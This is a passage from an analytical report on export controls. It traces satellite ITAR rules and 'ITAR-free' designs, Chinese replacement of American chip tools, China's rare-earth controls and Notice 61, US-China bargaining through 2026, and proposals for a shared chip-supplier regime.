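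The rule made it worthwhile for a satellite builder to remove listed parts only if it removed all of them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* put a Chinese launch bid at up to 40 per cent below Western competitors' bids. Suppose a Western launch costs $100 million and a Chinese one $60 million, and the satellite has 50 listed American parts, each of which adds $250,000 to the satellite's cost if replaced. Replacing all 50 costs $12.5 million and saves $40 million on the launch. Replacing 49 costs $12.25 million and leaves the satellite barred from the Chinese rocket. Under a 25 per cent threshold, the builder could have stopped replacing parts much sooner.

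### "ITAR-free" satellites

The French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002, and a Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005, according to *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020). The label meant the satellite had no parts from the munitions list, but it could still contain American parts whose makers had classified them as ordinary dual-use goods.

Some component makers then designed out American parts too. The European Space Agency's study of ITAR led to a new version of a star tracker, an instrument used to keep a satellite pointing the right way, that had French components instead of American ones. American suppliers told the Bureau of Industry and Security that European customers had asked local companies to design equivalents of their products. Those companies could then sell worldwide, including in the United States, and spread their costs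 over more sales.

Other customers didn't need a Chinese rocket but wanted to avoid delays. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that in 2003 Arabsat chose the European builder Astrium over its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also gave Astrium an order after tiring of the approval process. These orders show that customers preferred not to deal with an American builder, but not that Astrium had removed American parts from its satellites.

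### The investigation of Thales

SpaceNews reported that in 2008 the State Department began investigating whether Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, was illegally sending American hardware to China. Thales used a French blocking law to resist requests for information about the W3C satellite, according to Export Law Blog's *U.S. Threatens Thales Alenia Space over “ITAR-Free” Satellite*. The department then warned that it might refuse licences to Thales's American suppliers, Reuters reported. Thales had sales of about €2 billion a year and used American parts in other products, so a refusal would have put far more than its Chinese launches at risk.

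In July 2013 one supplier, Aeroflex, agreed to an $8 million penalty to settle 158 alleged violations. Between 2001 and 2003 it had shipped 100 custom-made chips to France for the Spacebus 4000, the design that Thales sold as ITAR-free. Aeroflex had classified the chips as dual-use when they belonged on the munitions list. Satellites with these chips later launched from China, according to SpaceNews.

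Thales had previously accused the State Department of adding ordinary components to the munitions list to stop sales to China. In August 2013 the company instead said that American suppliers had been misclassifying parts since about 2000, SpaceNews reported. Thales needed the department's goodwill, so its statement calls for some caution, but Aeroflex had itself disclosed nearly all of its own violations. Thales dropped the ITAR-free line, whose best-known design had depended on incorrect paperwork from suppliers.

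### The reform of 2013 and 2014

By then the US government wanted to loosen the rules. The Departments of Defense and State found in 2012 that equivalents of many American satellite parts were available elsewhere, so strict controls drove away customers and protected little. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to 36 close partners. It approved 95.7 per cent without conditions, and only 0.3 per cent were refused, or were returned for lack of information.

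In early 2013 Congress let the president move satellites off the munitions list again. The State Department (2014) published its revised list in May 2014, and most commercial satellites returned to the dual-use rules that November. The ordinary de minimis threshold of 25 per cent for US content applied to most destinations, but the threshold was zero for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to slides by Wolf, the former export control official. A European satellite with one specially designed American connector could therefore go to Brazil without a US licence, but not to China.

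The reform removed much of the reason to avoid American parts in satellites for other markets. It did little for a company that wanted to use Chinese rockets, and Hoffner argues that this is why Congress accepted it.

### Conflicting estimates of the damage

Critics of the 1999 law often cite the fall in the American share of the satellite market, but their figures measure different things. The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbied for reform, gave three sets of figures, reported in SatNews (2009), Satellite Today's *AIA Pushes For Easing Export Controls On Satellites* (2009) and SatNews (2012).

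| What the share measures | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–1998) | 42% (2002–2006) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 65% (2002–2006) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| The same, but only those in high, geosynchronous orbits | 72% (1994–1998) | 62% (2002–2006) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
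| Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (by 2006) | The Space Review |
| Export market | About 70% (1995) | 25% (2005) | Industry association, in SatNews |
| Commercial satellites | 73% | 27% | Industry association, in Satellite Today |
| Global satellite manufacturing | 65% | As low as 30% | Industry association, in SatNews |

The fall ranges from 10 to 46 percentage points. American companies built large fleets of small satellites for Iridium and Globalstar in the late 1990s, which raised their share just before the law changed. Counting only satellites in geosynchronous orbits excludes these fleets and cuts the fall in launches from 19 points to 10.

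Hoffner gives other reasons to doubt that ITAR caused most of the decline. The industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, usually at least three years after the order, so many satellites in the "before" figures were ordered during an earlier period when ITAR applied. The telecommunications industry slumped in the early 2000s, when the American share fell most, and European governments were building up their own space industries anyway. The American share of manufacturing revenue also recovered to 69 per cent in 2013, while ITAR still applied. But this revenue series includes government satellites, so American military orders may explain part of the recovery.

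Estimates of lost sales avoid some of these problems because companies report their own experience, although companies have an interest in reporting large losses. The $2.35 billion in the Air Force study is about $590 million a year, which was roughly 1 per cent of American space revenue but 17 per cent of foreign sales. The 2014 survey found losses of $988 million to $2 billion over four years, or $250–500 million a year. The industry association's estimate of $21 billion from 1999 to 2009 is several times higher per year. The surveys point to a moderate loss, which fell mainly on companies that depended on exports.

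### Chinese replacements for American chip technology

CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* distinguishes designing out an American technology (finding another source for it) from "designing around" it (inventing something that makes it unnecessary). Chinese companies are doing both, but the figures for chipmaking machines mostly reflect designing out.

Chinese machines made up about 35 per cent of those installed in China's chip factories in 2025, up from about 25 per cent a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). But they accounted for only about 23 per cent of what Chinese companies spent on new machines, according to *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026). The difference suggests that Chinese factories still import many of their most expensive machines.

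Chinese toolmakers' progress varies by type of machine. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) found that they had gained market share in etching, cleaning, deposition and ion implantation, which alters silicon's electrical properties. They remained weak in lithography and lost ground in machines for assembling and testing chips.

China has since started making its own immersion DUV machines, according to *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026). The lithography company SMEE says that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its systems for printing chips are Chinese, according to *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (DIGITIMES, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how finely the machines print or how reliably they run.

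The memory maker YMTC aims for 70 per cent of its chipmaking tools to be domestic, but it still needs foreign tools to make its advanced chips (Li 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*). Nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 per cent in the first half of 2026. Their profit margins mostly did not improve (Hsiao 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*).

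Substitution is harder to measure for AI chips. In October 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that his company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. He said this before the United States decided to consider H200 sales case by case. Chinese processors may not have filled the whole gap, because Chinese companies could also use smuggled chips, older stocks or computing power rented abroad.

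There is strong evidence that Chinese companies are replacing foreign tools, but less agreement about why. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls: Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* argues that US controls "turbocharged" the effort by making American suppliers seem unreliable. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* replies that China wanted to end its dependence on foreign machines long before the United States expanded its controls. These explanations can both be true, because a Chinese factory that could buy a proven American machine had little reason to risk an untested domestic one, even if its government wanted it to. The controls stopped some factories from buying American machines and made the supply less secure for others. A recent worldwide shortage of chipmaking equipment has also pushed Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers.

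### Avoidance by companies in allied countries

A Japanese or South Korean toolmaker could gain Chinese customers by offering machines that need no US licence. The evidence that allied companies have redesigned products to do this is much weaker than the evidence from satellites. Studies summarised in 2024 by CEPA, a Washington research group, found that China had bought more from non-American companies with similar technology. But if a Chinese factory replaces an Applied Materials machine with one from Tokyo Electron, the sales figures are the same whether or not Tokyo Electron has removed any American parts. The Dutch and Japanese rules were also narrower than the American ones, so Dutch and Japanese companies could gain business without redesigning anything.

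The exemptions for countries with equivalent controls further reduce the incentive to design out American parts. A Dutch company that removed every American component from a restricted machine would still need a Dutch licence to send it to China. The MATCH Act could increase the incentive if it imposed American rules on sales that the Dutch government would have allowed.

### Costs to American chip suppliers

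Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. They found that the suppliers often ended relations with other Chinese customers too, and that the suppliers' profits, employment and stock market value fell. The fall in market value totaled $130 billion, which reflects investors' expectations rather than lost sales.

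CSIS's *Collateral Damage* notes that the suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones in allied countries. American semiconductor companies have high fixed costs, including nearly $50 billion in capital spending in 2022, so when sales fall, each chip or machine has to cover more of those costs. Lower revenue also leaves less for research. Satellite suppliers reported similar effects, but the United States deliberately gave up some of the chip sales to slow China down. Sales lost to an allied competitor, however, bring no security benefit if China gets a similar machine anyway.

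### Why chips are harder to free from US rules

To make an ITAR-free satellite, a European builder had to check the satellite's parts. Because of the FDPR, a chip designer also has to check the software it uses and the machines in the factory that makes its chips, and a toolmaker has to check how the chips inside its machines were made. Where the de minimis threshold is zero, replacing most of the American parts does not free a product from US controls.

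Replacing only some American tools may not free a chip factory from US controls either. A factory that reached YMTC's target of 70 per cent domestic tools could still come under the FDPR if one essential machine among the other 30 per cent derived from listed American technology. A company also cannot count on the rules staying the same. The munitions-list law for satellites stood for more than a decade, long enough for Alcatel to design and sell a product that avoided it, but in 2020 the United States closed a gap in its Huawei rule after three months.

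An allied toolmaker could avoid the part of the rule that depends on how its chips were made by buying chips from a production line with no American-derived equipment. China has the strongest reason to build such a line, and would probably succeed first with older kinds of chips. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) describes Chinese factories as busy and profitable in that market but still behind in lithography and precision measurement. Older chips would be good enough for many of the control systems inside a chipmaking machine. The toolmaker would still have to replace any other listed American technology in the machine. It would also need to be sure of its suppliers' records, which Thales was not.

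## China's export controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths

While Chinese factories were replacing American tools, the Chinese government began restricting exports of materials that foreign factories buy from China. Gallium and germanium go into semiconductor components, optical systems and telecommunications equipment. Rare earths are 17 metals. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles work at high temperatures. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

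### From licences to a ban, 2023–2024

In August 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. That December it restricted graphite exports and banned exports of magnet-making technology, and in September 2024 it added controls on antimony (S&P Global, 2025).

On 2 December 2024 the United States extended its controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. The next day China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) issued *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which banned the export of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle". The notice also banned exports of any dual-use item to American military users.

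Under the notice, anyone in any country who passes the restricted Chinese goods to an American organisation or individual could face legal action. A Belgian dealer who resold Chinese germanium to a company in Ohio could therefore break Chinese law. Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US* describes this clause as new in Chinese export rules. Like American re-export controls, the clause applies to goods after they leave their country of origin, but not to goods a foreign company has made itself.

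Some Chinese metal still reached American buyers. Reuters found in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, about as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, and both had become leading buyers of Chinese antimony.

### The rare-earth licences of April 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. The rule, MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告 2025 年第 18 号* (2025), covers alloys, compounds and magnets as well as the pure metals.

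Exporters had to apply case by case, and approvals were slow. Chinese customs data show that magnet exports fell to 1,238 tonnes in May, about 74 per cent less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week that month, Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift in Japan, and several European parts makers shut production lines. In Europe, the price of dysprosium tripled to $850 a kilogram within weeks, and terbium rose from $965 to $3,000, according to the price-reporting agency Argus. After China and the United States reached a truce, magnet exports recovered to 3,188 tonnes in June and 6,146 in August.

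An ordinary licence requirement that Chinese customs officers could enforce at their own ports caused all this damage. The damage shows how much foreign factories depend on Chinese materials, but it is weak evidence of whether China could control trade between other countries.

In February 2026 China put 20 Japanese organisations, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list for dual-use exports. Japan's imports of dysprosium raw material fell by 82 per cent in the first half of the year, according to a headline in *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The figure does not show how much of the fall came from refused licences and how much from orders that Japanese companies never placed or moved elsewhere.

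### The October 2025 rules beside the American ones

On 29 September 2025 the United States issued its affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The rule added listed owners' stakes together, so a business owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another would face the same licence requirements as its owners.

China announced new controls ten days later. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) was the first to claim control over goods made abroad. The table draws on the notice and on the law firm Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), which compares the Chinese and American rules.

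| Clause | United States | China, Notice 61 |
|---|---|---|
| **Content** | Foreign goods with more than 25% controlled American content; 10% or zero in some cases | Foreign-made magnets and sputtering targets with 0.1% or more of listed Chinese rare earths, by value |
| **Technology** | Foreign goods made with listed American technology or software, or in plants that depend on them | Listed rare-earth items made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling |
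| **Origin** | American goods stay under US law | Listed Chinese items stay under Chinese law |
| **Affiliates** | Companies at least half owned by listed ones need the same licences | Refusal in principle for subsidiaries at least half owned by a company on China's control list or watch list |
| **Military users** | Special restrictions for certain countries | Refusal in principle for all foreign military users |

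Sputtering targets are blocks of metal from which chipmakers deposit thin films. The notice also provided for case-by-case review of items intended for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller or memory chips of 256 or more layers, or for developing AI with potential military uses.

In the Chinese text of the second clause, from MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025), the phrase "originally produced in China" describes the technology. A magnet made with that technology could therefore need a Chinese licence even if all its metal is Australian. A translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology applies the phrase to the rare earths instead.

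A companion notice restricted rare-earth technology. Chinese citizens now needed permission to give substantive help to rare-earth mining and processing abroad, according to Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths*. The United States had imposed a similar limit on Americans who help advanced Chinese chip factories.

### A magnet made in Germany

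Suppose a German company makes a 100-gram neodymium magnet that sells for $12. It contains 3 grams of Chinese dysprosium, worth $0.90 at an invented price of $300 a kilogram. Neodymium is not on the notice's list of metals, so only the dysprosium counts. The dysprosium makes up 7.5 per cent of the magnet's value (0.90 ÷ 12), which is 75 times the Chinese threshold but well below the usual American one.

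The list also includes parts and modules that contain such magnets. If a Czech company puts the magnet into a $400 motor, the dysprosium makes up 0.225 per cent of the motor's value, so the company would need a Chinese licence to export the motor. If six of these motors go into a $20,000 robot, the dysprosium's share falls to 0.027 per cent, below the threshold.

The answer would also depend on the buyer.

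| Buyer of the German magnet | Outcome under Notice 61 |
|---|---|
| An ordinary washing-machine maker in Japan | Licence needed |
| Subaru, on the watch list | Refusal in principle |
| The US Air Force | Refusal in principle |
| A Dutch maker of machines for 14-nanometre chips | Case-by-case review |
| A factory in China | No licence under this notice |

The German company could switch to dysprosium from another country, but the rule would still apply if it used Chinese magnet-making technology.

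ASML worried about the rule and lobbied Dutch and American officials for alternatives, according to a source quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths*. A complete lithography machine might have fallen below the 0.1 per cent threshold, since at the price used above, a $100 million machine would need more than 330 kilograms of Chinese dysprosium to reach it. Spare motors and modules cost far less and could easily exceed it.

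### Where the likeness fails

The two governments control different kinds of inputs. A little dysprosium can be essential to a motor but make up almost none of the finished product's cost, so a threshold of 25 per cent of the product's value would have covered hardly any foreign goods. The American rules rely on machines and software that few companies can make. Other countries have rare-earth ores and can learn to refine them, though building mines and refineries takes years and Chinese producers can undercut new competitors on price.

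The inputs also differ in how long they last. A chip factory can use an American machine for many years with spare parts and software, whereas a magnet factory uses up its dysprosium and has to keep buying more. China can therefore cause a shortage within weeks, as it did in 2025, while American controls do more to limit what Chinese companies can build next.

China's version of the direct-product rule is also much narrower. It covers a short list of rare-earth items and has no clause covering goods made in plants whose equipment derives from Chinese technology.

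The largest difference between the US and Chinese controls is enforcement abroad. The United States has fined exporters of foreign-made goods, such as Seagate, and has officers abroad who check shipments. China has no comparable record because the government suspended the notice on 7 November 2025, before its clauses on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December (ChemRadar, *Announcement of the Ministry of Commerce 2025 No. 61*, 2025).

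Notice 61 would have depended heavily on companies' own paperwork. Each seller would have had to give the next buyer a declaration of the percentage of controlled Chinese content. But refiners can mix metal from several countries, and a finished magnet carries no record of where its dysprosium came from. Applicants would also have had to tell the Chinese government who their customers were, which an arms supplier might be unwilling or legally unable to do.

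China has kept working on enforcement during the truce. Since July 2026 its commerce ministry has offered rewards for tips about illegal mineral exports, including those routed through third countries, and lighter penalties for companies that report their own violations (Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026)). These measures should help most against exporters inside China. Abroad, the government's main threat is still to withhold future supplies.

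### Chips for magnets

The United States and China began bargaining with their export controls in 2025. In May they agreed to lower their tariffs, but the United States accused China of delaying rare-earth licences and restricted exports of chip-design software. It lifted those restrictions in early July, after China promised at talks in London to issue licences faster.

In April the United States had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a licence. In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to the talks on magnets. Nvidia and AMD agreed in August to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such chip sales to China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security risks.

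The affiliates rule and Notice 61 caused a second confrontation that autumn. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. Each side suspended its new export rules for a year. The White House said China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium and other minerals, and described this as the de facto removal of controls imposed since 2023. But China did not repeal the licence requirements.

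Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. Sellers would pay the US government 25 per cent, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 and presented it as a way to strengthen American security (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

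China was slow to accept the concession. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the United States had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had shipped none. The first chips went to ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

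Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and did not explain why (Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). The Chinese government wants domestic companies to replace American chips, so it valued permission to buy them less than the volume of American lobbying might suggest.

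### The extensions of November 2026

The suspensions were due to end in November 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on 9 November China extended its suspension to the same date.

The United States released its rule on remote access to AI chips less than a week later. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", a term that would also fit Notice 61. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng reported in *Trump,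 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

China still extended another concession five days later, its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The new end date is 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

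| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | In force |
| US licence requirements for AI chips, including the November 2026 rule | In force |
| Chinese controls on 16 American organisations | Suspended until 10 January, though exporters still need licences |
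| China's October 2025 controls, including five more rare earths and Notice 61 | Suspended until 10 January |
| US affiliates rule | Suspended until 10 January |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January |

China can use the measures still in force to bargain with other governments. In October 2026 its commerce ministry said it was ready to keep easing rare-earth licensing for Europe and hoped that European governments would help with export licences for Chinese companies in return.

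### Did China copy the United States?

The wording of Notice 61 is the best evidence that China drew on American export rules. The notice combines a content threshold, a direct-product test and a 50 per cent ownership test, all of which the United States already used. Jones Day says the ownership test was new to Chinese export rules and seems to be a direct response to the American one. China's commerce ministry defended the controls to reporters as common international practice, according to *Ministry of Commerce*, a record of its answers published by the metals-market service SMM.

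There is also good evidence that China planned these controls. Its export control law took effect in December 2020. Article 49 of the regulations it published in October 2024, almost a year before the US affiliates rule, provides the power to control foreign-made goods. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2025), in *中国出口管制新规要点解析*, concluded that the October 2025 measures both responded to recent American restrictions and completed a system China was already building.

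Article 49 predates the affiliates rule, so China did not invent the power in response to it. China could still have copied the United States' direct-product rule, which has much the same structure and had been used against Huawei four years before Article 49.

China would probably have restricted rare earths without the American example. In 2010 it cut its export quotas by about 40 per cent, and shipments to Japan stopped during a territorial dispute. It abandoned the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. China had long condemned extraterritorial controls, but the American rules gave it a design to follow and an answer to critics when it claimed control over magnets made in Germany. The American rules therefore probably influenced the form and timing of China's extraterritorial controls more than its decision to use minerals as leverage.

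### What bargaining does to durability

China's suspended rules on foreign-made goods will apply from 11 January 2027 if neither government acts, according to Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025). China would not have to draft or negotiate anything, so the rules can return quickly. Suspension may also help China keep its leverage, because buyers have less reason to pay for other sources while Chinese supplies continue.

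Suppose a refinery outside China costs $500 million and will earn $900 million over its lifetime if China enforces strict controls, but only $200 million if trade stays open. The investor breaks even when 900*p* + 200(1 − *p*) = 500, where *p* is the probability of strict controls. This gives *p* = 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A truce that lowers the investor's estimate of *p* from 60 to 30 per cent would stop the project, even though a 30 per cent chance of another shortage is still serious. Governments can offset the lower expected earnings by guaranteeing a price or lending money.

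The American concessions are harder to reverse than China's. Chinese companies that received H200s can use them for years, whatever happens in January. The delay to the affiliates rule has given listed companies more than a year to buy through subsidiaries or reduce their stakes in them to below 50 per cent. American companies can stockpile gallium and magnets in the same period, but those stocks will eventually run out.

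Bargaining also makes it harder for the United States to justify asking allies such as the Netherlands to accept losses. This is one reason the MATCH Act's sponsors want to write minimum equipment controls into law.

So far, the United States has traded away controls on older chips and on the affiliates of listed companies. It has kept its core controls, which limit Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it tightened the rules on rented computing power during the truce. Even so, companies on both sides now have reason to treat any particular rule as temporary. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought the United States had gained little from its three summits with China that year.

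## Proposals for a shared chip-supplier regime

European governments object more to the United States writing chip controls than to the controls themselves. When Sefcovic, the EU's trade chief, criticised the MATCH Act, he also offered to deepen coordination with the United States "on an equal footing", Xinhua reported. A shared regime would give the allies a say in the rules, as COCOM did.

There are three main proposals for a shared chip-supplier regime. Wolf, a former US export control official, and Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, called for a successor to COCOM (Wolf and Weinstein 2022). Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge used the NPT as a model in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, proposed small groups for particular technologies in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls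 for a Competitive World* (Ford 2022).

| | Who would join | Who would decide | What they would control | What members would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wolf and Weinstein** | "Techno-democracies"; the first members are left open | Members together, with no voting rule given | Items, uses and buyers that existing groups cannot cover | Easier trade with one another; relief from most US extraterritorial controls |
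| **Belfield** | The states that make advanced chips, then any state that accepts the safeguards | Members, with an international agency checking compliance | The most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | Access to the chips |
| **Ford** | For chips: the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Britain | Members together, with no voting rule given | Technology going to rival states | Looser controls on trade among friends |

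### A successor to COCOM

Wolf and Weinstein wrote in the months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The allies had just restricted exports to Russia of many commercial goods that were on none of the existing groups' lists. Until then, most allied governments had said that their laws allowed them to control little beyond those lists. Wolf and Weinstein wanted to make this cooperation permanent before it faded.

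The allies would first draw up a common document listing the controls they had already placed on Russia. They would then sign a charter and quickly agree on a first new control to show that the regime worked. The most likely choice was a licence requirement for unlisted goods going to military users in countries under an arms embargo. Each member would need a law that let it control unlisted goods and single out particular countries.

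In return, the United States would stop applying most of its extraterritorial controls to members' exports. It has since offered a similar exemption for chipmaking equipment without creating a regime, so allies can already get part of this benefit.

The regime would also deal with China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, supply chain security and the use of commercial technology to abuse human rights. Wolf and Weinstein ruled out protectionism but admitted it would be hard to tell a security control from a trade barrier.

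US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and BIS head Alan Estevez supported the idea, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). By July 2022, the United States had begun approaching allies. Fortnam (2022) reported in *New export control regime requirements* that several former officials advised limiting membership to a few countries that make sensitive technologies. That October, the United States issued its chip rules alone.

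A year after their first article, Wolf and Weinstein proposed a more modest start. *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* sets out ten standards for national export control systems, including the ability to impose controls quickly outside the existing lists and to share declassified intelligence about buyers.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's agreement follows the NPT's rule on nuclear exports. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless it met safeguards set with the help of a new International AI Agency. The state would have to keep track of its chips and regulate companies that train the largest AI models, for example by requiring risk assessments and independent tests.

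Belfield would introduce the system in four stages:

- Six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) report chip transfers to a registry.
- Auditors make random checks, and the last recorded holder of a missing chip is responsible for it.
- Manufacturers build security features into the chips, such as a way to verify their location.
- Members refuse large quantities of chips to states outside the agreement.

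The registry would be useful even if the later stages never happened. If members shared it with Malaysia, for instance, it could supply the importers' names that the country's trade minister has asked for.

The agreement would not affect most of the chip trade. Belfield and his colleagues estimated that it would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

### Ford's small groups

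Ford would keep the nuclear groups because he thinks the United States, Russia and China, which all have nuclear weapons, still share an interest in keeping other states from getting them. They share no such interest in restricting advanced chips, because the United States wants to keep those chips from China.

Ford would control technology by destination, with very strict limits for rivals, loose ones for friends, and a middle group that could earn better treatment by cooperating. He argues that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which moves technology freely between companies and the armed forces, makes a buyer's civilian status meaningless. If he is right, the first control that Wolf and Weinstein proposed would do little, because it depends on identifying military users.

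Ford blames large memberships and consensus decision-making for the older groups' failures. The NSG, for instance, has not made the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, a general condition of supply. Suppliers that don't require it can use this as a selling point, and Ford names China, Russia and South Korea among them. But South Korea would also belong to his proposed chip group, so his example suggests that friendly states undercut one another too.

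### Pax Silica

The closest thing to a government initiative for a shared chip-supplier regime is Pax Silica, a US-led group formed in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the group's founding declaration as non-binding and finds no new chip policies in it. Nine more signatories joined in June 2026, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).

In November 2026, ten of the partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. The declaration set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports proposals for a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and raises the question of how governments will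 pay for and monitor them.

*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the Emirates and Britain. Singapore and the Emirates could help stop diversion. But the Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, did not sign, and the declaration cannot serve as a supplier agreement without them. Signing did not bring relief from American rules either. Within days, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore.

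### Do fewer suppliers make agreement easier?

Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods because fewer companies make them. He cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the NSG's dual-use goods. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, and these are concentrated in five countries.

A small group has an advantage under a consensus rule because each extra member is another possible veto. Suppose each government has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a new control, whatever the others do. Five governments would all accept it 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), but the NSG's 48 members would do so only 0.6 per cent of the time (0.9⁴⁸). In practice, governments persuade one another, and the NSG agrees on changes far more often than this.

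However, Belfield counts companies, and a supplier regime depends on agreement among governments, each of which holds a veto. A regime covering 59 manufacturers in three countries would need only three governments to agree. The NSG began with only seven governments, yet France kept full-scope safeguards out of the guidelines until 1992.

A single supplier has no rivals to undercut it, but it may still want to sell. In the earlier example, a contract was worth 10 to the seller, and each country lost 6 from the resulting danger. A sole supplier would therefore sell, for a net gain of 4. If four other countries each faced the same loss of 6, they could pay the supplier 1.25 each to refuse. The supplier would then get 5 instead of 4, and each of the others would lose 1.25 instead of 6.

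The Netherlands is in a similar position with ASML's lithography machines. It bears much of the cost of refusing sales to China, while the United States and other allies share the benefit. None of the three proposals includes a fund to compensate a supplier for lost sales.

### When the target is a major customer

Lind and Mastanduno reject Wolf and Weinstein's proposal. Most advanced economies have close ties to the United States but also depend heavily on trade with China, and a formal regime would make them choose, or appear to choose, between the two. Many governments hesitated to take sides in 1949, when they had much less trade to lose. Lind and Mastanduno think South Korea, for example, might decline to join. The United States might then impose secondary sanctions, the kind of pressure the regime was meant to replace.

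They also expect a formal regime to tempt the United States to use controls for wider foreign policy aims. Wolf and Weinstein's proposal makes this more likely because it includes human rights and supply chains. Members will find it harder to agree on broader controls.

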